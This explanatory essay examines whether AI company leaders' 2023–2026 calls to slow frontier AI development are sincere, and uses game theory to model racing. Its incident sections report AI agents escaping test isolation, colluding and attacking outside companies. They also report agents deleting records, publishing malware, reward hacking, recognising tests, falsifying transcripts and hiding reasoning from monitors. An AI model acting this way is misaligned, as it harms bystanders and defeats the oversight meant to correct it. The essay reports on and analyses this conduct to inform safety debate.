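# Why AI leaders publicly call for restraint, and whether they mean it

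## What AI leaders have asked for since 2023

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI might soon improve faster than people could learn to control it, and that the companies building the strongest models, including his own, should slow down. Leading figures at three rival companies publicly agreed with him within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, quoted it on X and added "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that he too thought "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind,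 wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right.

These four men help to run frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable AI models. Since 2023 most of them have said that the technology could one day do enormous harm, perhaps even end human life, yet they have continued to build it, so many people doubt that they mean what they say. It is hard to judge whether they do without separating their warnings from their calls for restraint. Someone who calls for restraint goes beyond warning of danger and asks for development to be slower, narrower or conditional on safety, which would cost somebody money.

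AI leaders were also far from unanimous in September. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, answered that each company should make its own models safe at its own pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for any new laws.

### The September essay

Amodei gives two reasons for asking when he did. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models do more and more of the work of building their more capable successors. He thinks companies should pursue this process, called recursive self-improvement, "very carefully, if at all". His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face's.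 The damage was small, but he fears that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

His remedy has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models.
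2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Huamani writes that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and names METR, a research group that tests AI models, as a suitable supplier. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission from the essay that shows why a company would need them. Anthropic's published model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

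Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Evaluators make it possible to check a company's promises, but a company could let them in and keep training at full speed. The slowing would come from agreements among companies and governments, which depend on others. Some of these agreements would also need government help to be legal, since competition law can restrict rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, a commentary in the French review Le Grand Continent, described the measures as modest and as the first of this kind that an AI laboratory had committed itself to alone. Both descriptions seem fair.

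### What "pacing" means

A pause temporarily stops the training or release of more capable models, while pacing slows the rate at which models become more capable. Amodei explicitly wants pacing. He wants companies to take adequate time over alignment, which is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so. Altman makes the same distinction. Huamani quotes him as expecting progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring takes significant resources. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation for pacing, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

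Some of the people most worried about AI think this is backwards. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume, slowly, only if the talks failed.

None of the endorsements specifies how much slower "pacing" would be. Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he also writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. The longest slowdown he would accept therefore depends on the estimated size of that lead. A chief executive could sincerely endorse "pacing" and mean either a few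 more weeks of testing or a two-year delay. Berkowitz wondered the day after whether the four would agree on what "slow" meant, and nothing they had written by then showed that they did.

### The pause letter, the hearing and the extinction statement

The first prominent request for a pause came from outside the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including the makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" (quoted in a report by The Verge, reposted by the blog Joe.My.God.).

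Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories. Musk was one of them, which Berkowitz overlooks in writing that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also signed, though he did not agree with everything in the letter. In a post included in PetaPixel's *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause* (2023), he said it was unsafe to race ahead with something its creators considered a possible existential risk, one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. "Time to take a breath, coordinate and carry on," he wrote, adding that the pause was only for the largest models.

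Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies the pause would have bound, did not sign. The company heads who did, Musk and Mostaque, had no model near the GPT-4 threshold, so the pause would hardly have stopped them. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Altman instead called for restraint in the form of conditions on development, and did not ask anyone to go slower. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a new government agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards that models would have to pass and audits by independent experts. When the senators raised the pause letter, he replied that its framing was mistaken and that what mattered was the tests a model had to pass. He added that OpenAI was not then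 training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. Signing required little of them, because the statement contains no request to stop, slow or license anything. It is purely a warning, and it does not show that the leaders wanted a slowdown in 2023.

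### From limited rules to a slowdown in 2026

Amodei's published position changed considerably in eight months. In January 2026, he described the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* but complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wanted limited rules for the time being. He wrote that much stronger action might become right, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough about the danger to write suitable rules. According to Puel, he also held in January that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

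By June Amodei thought part of the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, had shown that AI models could threaten banks and infrastructure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for rules like those for aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Amodei still did not ask for slower development. He wrote that more aggressive measures might be necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he did not want to ask for them before the evidence supported them.

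Anthropic went further in June by calling for a verifiable way to pause, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In a summary of the proposal by Fudan University in Shanghai, the leading laboratories would set up a mechanism to slow or pause the training of frontier models together, and a pause by one alone would achieve much less.

By mid-July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a detailed statement that the most advanced models needed regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that month described this as the first time all three had agreed on it in writing. Hassabis wanted a standards body, probably funded by industry and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk, in an interview that summer, preferred to let competitors examine each other's new models for a week or two before release.

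In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not say it should do so yet. On 29 July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

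*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Days before Amodei's essay, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the company would press for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". Most of the ideas voiced during the nine hours of 12 September had been circulating for weeks, so the statements were startling mainly because of who made them and how quickly they came.

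### Why a slowdown now and not in 2023

In his September essay, Amodei explains why he half accepts in 2026 what he rejected in 2023. He writes that the question in 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, so he argues that researchers could now use an extra year to run useful experiments on how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

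This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. The signatories of 2023 proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits. That is close to what Amodei now wants from common standards and embedded evaluators, and it did not require capable models to study. In the June essay, he replies that rules written before the dangers took shape would probably have missed the important ones and wasted effort on the rest. But slow legislatures are a reason to start early, and he opens the same essay by complaining about how slowly they move. He judges that even the early actions of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology.

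One point in Amodei's favour is that he said in January what would change his mind, and in September he pointed to events that, if he describes them correctly, meet that condition. Someone inventing a rationale for political convenience would be less likely to have published the condition beforehand. But Amodei himself judged whether it had been met, and the obstacle he had thought decisive in January, that autocracies would not stop, was still there in September. By then he treated it as a limit on how far to slow down rather than a reason not to.

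### Three senses of sincerity

Asking whether these leaders "mean it" combines three questions. The first is whether they believe their warnings are true. The second is whether they would accept the restraint they ask for, along with its drawbacks. The third is whether they are hiding other reasons for asking.

Suppose a mother asks her daughter's school to close the street outside to cars at drop-off time because, she says, a car will eventually hit a child. She may believe this but plan to talk her way past the barrier on the first wet morning, in which case she has the belief without the intention to comply. She may think the street is perfectly safe but be quite willing to walk, in which case she has the intention without the belief. Or she may believe what she says and walk every day once the street is closed, but never mention that she lives two minutes from the school and that other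 parents' cars block her driveway, in which case she lacks only candour. The street is equally dangerous in all three cases. If she keeps driving until the closure begins, her neighbours can't tell from that alone which case is hers, because one car fewer would hardly change the street.

Amodei has at times been candid about his position. In the January essay, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of January 2026, he called it "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company" and named AI companies as a danger in their own right. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His willingness to accept such a plan is therefore weak evidence of how much he would give up for safety. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. Such statements may well be true,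 but an insincere person could make them just as easily. A costly signal, an act that would require more sacrifice than an insincere person would accept, is much better evidence of intention than a post on X.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test of this sort on the night of 12 September. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Berkowitz reports the challenge as a dare. It is a good dare, but the inference is hasty. A company that refuses to slow down alone may not intend to slow down at all, or it may want what it asked for, a slowdown that also binds its rivals. Its refusal would not show whether its chief executive believes the warning.

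## What developers mean when they say they lack full control

A frontier AI company owns its models, chooses their training data, pays for the computers, decides who may use the models and can switch them off. A chief executive who says the company lacks full control usually means it cannot reliably make a model behave as intended in every situation, or predict where it will misbehave. This is a weaker claim than saying the company has lost control. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI stopped its misbehaving agents, but it detected them only eight days after they had broken into another company.

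### Why owning a model is not the same as controlling it

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote line by line, so someone who finds a fault can look for the line that causes it. A large AI model is a network of billions of numbers that are set by training, not written by hand. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a program shows the model a huge amount of human writing and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the text well. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely. Developers therefore shape the behaviour indirectly, through the program, tasks and grader they write. Amodei wrote in January that training is closer to "growing" something than to "building"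 it.

The grader rewards what it can measure, which may differ from what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an AI agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It was harmless in the game, but more capable models find more elaborate ways to cheat.

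The effects of training can also spread in ways nobody planned. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it saw itself as a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that it should cheat, since this would help the researchers understand the tasks, a remedy that would be hard to derive from a design document.

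A developer can test the finished model, but only in situations that people have thought of and had time to test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. Ten thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, while ten million real tasks would produce about a hundred cases. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer represented the situation as a test, it behaved worse.

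Interpretability researchers look inside models to see how they work. At Anthropic, they can identify tens of millions of "features", patterns of activity in Claude that correspond to ideas people understand, and can change what the model does by activating some of them. They have also traced how Claude finds a rhyme or works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They cannot yet tell from Claude's internals what it would do in a situation that nobody has tried. Developers therefore rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, although this does not always include everything that affects the model's actions.

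In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said that researchers could not yet dependably align AI models and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

None of this makes disaster inevitable, and Amodei does not say it does. He rejects the theory that training must eventually produce models that seek power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says humanity's odds are good if people act decisively. In January he thought it feasible to train Claude, by the end of 2026, to "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution, Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values.

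### Control over models, rivals and users

People also say that AI is out of control when they mean the speed of the industry or what users do with the product. In June, Anthropic wrote that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to decide about safety "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*). A company in this position fully controls its own pace but has no control over its rivals'. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from the start of the year, when the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some of its demands on safety grounds, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

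Misuse is a separate problem, because a model that helps a fraudster may be doing exactly what its user asks. Making the model more obedient would not help and might make things worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

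These claims are easy to confuse because all of them can be true at once, but they excuse different things. A company surprised by its own model is claiming that it didn't know what the model would do, while one that carries on because its rivals do has made a decision, however strong the pressure. The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about how models behave, and they do not show that any company was unable to slow down.

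### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI reports that they gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. Nobody was hurt, as Amodei acknowledges, and the economic damage was minimal.

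Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Much of what is known about the agents' conduct comes from outside OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some carried on even though they had acknowledged in their written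 reasoning that the attack was outside their task, while others declined to take part.

The agents also gained nothing by it. OpenAI says most of them already had the answer they needed and kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the work, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of it. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed. The scale of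 the attack is well established, but the account of why OpenAI failed to stop it depends largely on what OpenAI has said.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a longer assessment. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

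These incidents did some damage. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into other parties' systems. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

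Anthropic's conclusions from these facts changed between July and September. It first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

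This revision deserves some weight because the July explanation was more favorable to Anthropic's product, but the harsher explanation fits the company's case for pacing, which the assessment mentions twice. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, but until METR reports, the finding of misalignment rests on the company's own analysis. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done, which counts against more alarming readings.

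In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create false identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the model's behaviour in that test as well.

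Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had found ways around another company's security (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Because four developers are involved, it is hard to blame one company's habits.

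*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published on 26 September, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. This figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces a large count. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment whose task it could solve only by leaving. But some episodes affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

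### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

By November the worry had moved to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, but others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

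The report is good evidence that serious doubt is common among people who work with these models, but weaker evidence that the doubters are right, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the tests they describe. In the replies that Mills prints, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

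One proposal under debate, keeping future frontier models inside the companies, would do much to limit misuse by the public but much less to control the models' own behaviour. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic was already using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

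### Carelessness or ignorance

Some critics think talk of uncontrollable AI hides ordinary decisions about testing and release. ABC7 Los Angeles cites observers who noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. In a section headed "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* insists on separating what the models did from what the system around them permitted.

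They have a strong case on the break-ins. OpenAI admits that it was not running the monitors that read its models' reasoning during these tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

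Running a test without safeguards is not careless in itself, because developers who want to know how well a model can hack have to let it try. But they should check that it can't reach systems outside the test. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. The public version was therefore probably much safer than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI knew that the test version lacked these protections.

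Carelessness does not explain why the models attacked strangers once they had the chance. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause in its training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's training seems to have reduced the problem without solving it, though the company cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. The British test is the clearest case of ignorance because the model had internet access by design, not through a faulty connection, though one can question the decision to grant it.

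Closer monitoring, the usual remedy, also seems to have limits. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the problem because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. Mills's sources said in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people watching. If the sources are right, developers will find it harder to supervise models by reading what they write.

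People in the industry disagree about how much simple precautions can achieve. Mills reported in September that some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, and that security researchers knew of simple fixes for parts of it. Other executives and researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every route a resourceful model might take.

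Whoever is right, a developer that cannot predict what its model will do has more reason to take precautions. Guidelight AI Standards, whose chief scientist is the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. According to a summary by the design company ZURB, OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Adler said that a company without a public plan was "winging it". Legal caution may partly explain the low scores, since a company that breaks a specific promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing. Still, Anthropic's low score is hard to reconcile with its warnings about how unpredictable its models are.

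### The objections of Zuckerberg and Huang

Zuckerberg replied to the September essay that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. Huamani reports that the incentive includes "significant liability" for harm. Zuckerberg is largely right about precautions, because a company can disconnect a test from the internet, switch on a monitor or act on a warning from its own staff without a treaty or its rivals' consent.

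Zuckerberg's claim about ability does not hold when nobody yet knows how to do what is required. Anthropic had strong reasons to make Mythos 5 safe and still did not foresee its behaviour. Meta's model had bypassed another company's security about six weeks before Zuckerberg wrote. Liability works well when a court can trace the damage and the company can pay for it, but it would do little about a catastrophe larger than the company's assets.

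Other industry figures think developers make control harder by how they design their models. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, shares the aim of safe development but says Anthropic increases the risk by treating Claude too much like a person.

Huang relies on the market. He thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident that customers will appreciate what it releases, and that innovation and safety can go together. Customers do punish unreliable products, and a business would have good reason to drop an agent that deleted its files. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, but that does not make his argument wrong. The argument is weak because the victims in 2026 were mostly bystanders, and the attacks happened in tests. Hugging Face had not bought the model that did most of the damage, and no customer could have turned it down, because OpenAI never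 planned to sell it.

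## The view that the calls are sincere and no company can slow down alone

On this view, AI leaders who call for restraint mean it. They believe AI is dangerous and would accept a slowdown that bound everyone, but they keep building because stopping alone would achieve little. Amodei and others who want a coordinated slowdown argue that a company slowing down alone would lose its place in the industry, and with it most of its influence over how safely others build AI. Zuckerberg and Huang, by contrast, think each company can set its own pace.

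On this view, someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, because the possible profits are enormous and several companies and at least two governments want it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and many of its researchers would soon work there too. In September, Amodei wrote that deciding not to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, though he also thought it reckless to build too quickly.

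It also matters who builds AI. Amodei thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. In November, he rejected the idea that AI is like "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, a careful company that drops out makes things worse, because it leaves the decisions to less careful ones. A company that believes this, and thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, has good reason to keep going and publicly ask for a rule that slows everyone.

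An AI leader who calls for restraint while still building AI is in much the same position as a fisherman who asks for catch limits while still fishing. If the fisherman stays in port, other boats catch the fish he would have caught, and the stock collapses anyway. Few people would call him a hypocrite for going out, though they might if he voted against the limits or caught more than he needed.

### The race to the top

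Amodei calls a careful company's good influence on its rivals a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and if its responsible practices attract staff and customers, rivals have a commercial reason to copy them. To encourage this, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

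Most of the evidence for this effect comes from Amodei, who is not neutral. In at least one public example, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so. But admitting evaluators harms a company's business much less than slowing down. A company can copy a rival's published safety technique without losing customers, but it may lose them if it copies a six-month delay. The race to the top is therefore likely to spread precautions that do little harm to business more readily than slowdowns. This may be why Amodei now wants legislation as well.

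Amodei also admits to "a real tension", because the leading company has the most influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this pushes its rivals to run both races. That is not worth doing if Anthropic's own standards are still much too low, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company does not have to lead to have some influence, so his argument is a stronger case for being near the front than for being first.

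### When racing always pays

A simple game shows why two companies might both race even if both would prefer to slow down. Each chooses to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The scores reflect how much a company likes each outcome, counting both profit and safety. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they share the market and the technology is safer. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 4, and the other gets 0.

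| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows down, the company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company could sincerely call for everyone to slow down, yet it would still race.

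Each company would gain by breaking a promise to pace, so a promise would not help, but enforcement would. Suppose a regulator imposed a penalty of 2 on any company that raced. Racing would then bring 2 against a pacing rival and −1 against a racing one, so pacing would be better in both cases. Any penalty greater than 1 has this effect, provided that the regulator can detect racing and enforce the penalty.

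Companies that expect to face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose each keeps to the slower pace until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each later round. With these payoffs, it should keep the agreement if the chance of another round is always greater than one in three. But recursive self-improvement could remove this deterrent, because a company that thinks one burst of progress would put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear how its rivals will respond.

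*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled an AI race long before the current calls for restraint. Each competitor in the model chooses how much safety to give up. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, a competitor's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. A company with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4. A rival with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.2, for a score of 0.5. The first company can regain the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.3. Each cut gives the other company a reason to cut further, even though a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing.

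### When a company fears its own product

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that winning the race is a company's best outcome. A chief executive who really expects the next generation of models to be dangerous might disagree. Suppose a company racing alone gets only 2, because it has won the market with a product its chief executive fears, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
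|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

A company still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to pace if its rival does. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though any of them can catch a hare alone. If both companies agree to pace and each trusts the other, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so it can hold without any penalty.

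But the companies must trust each other. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from pacing and 1 + *p* from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is greater than one half. This is harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose a company has four rivals, and any one of them can spoil the agreement by racing. If each independently has a 90% chance of pacing, the chance that all four do so is about 66%. If each has an 80% chance, it is only 41%, and the company should race. Anthropic has four such rivals in OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, and the head of Meta has publicly rejected the idea of pacing.

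Scholars disagree about which model from game theory better describes the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines competition between countries to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It notes that supporters of racing treat this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the gains and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

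*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe might be, as long as it would hurt all of them. To see how this might happen, suppose in the tables above that if one or both companies race, each suffers an extra 100 in expected harm. If the rival races, a company gets −100 by pacing and −99 by racing. Racing is still better by 1, and would be even if the harm were a million, so fear of disaster restrains a company only if its own restraint could help prevent the disaster.

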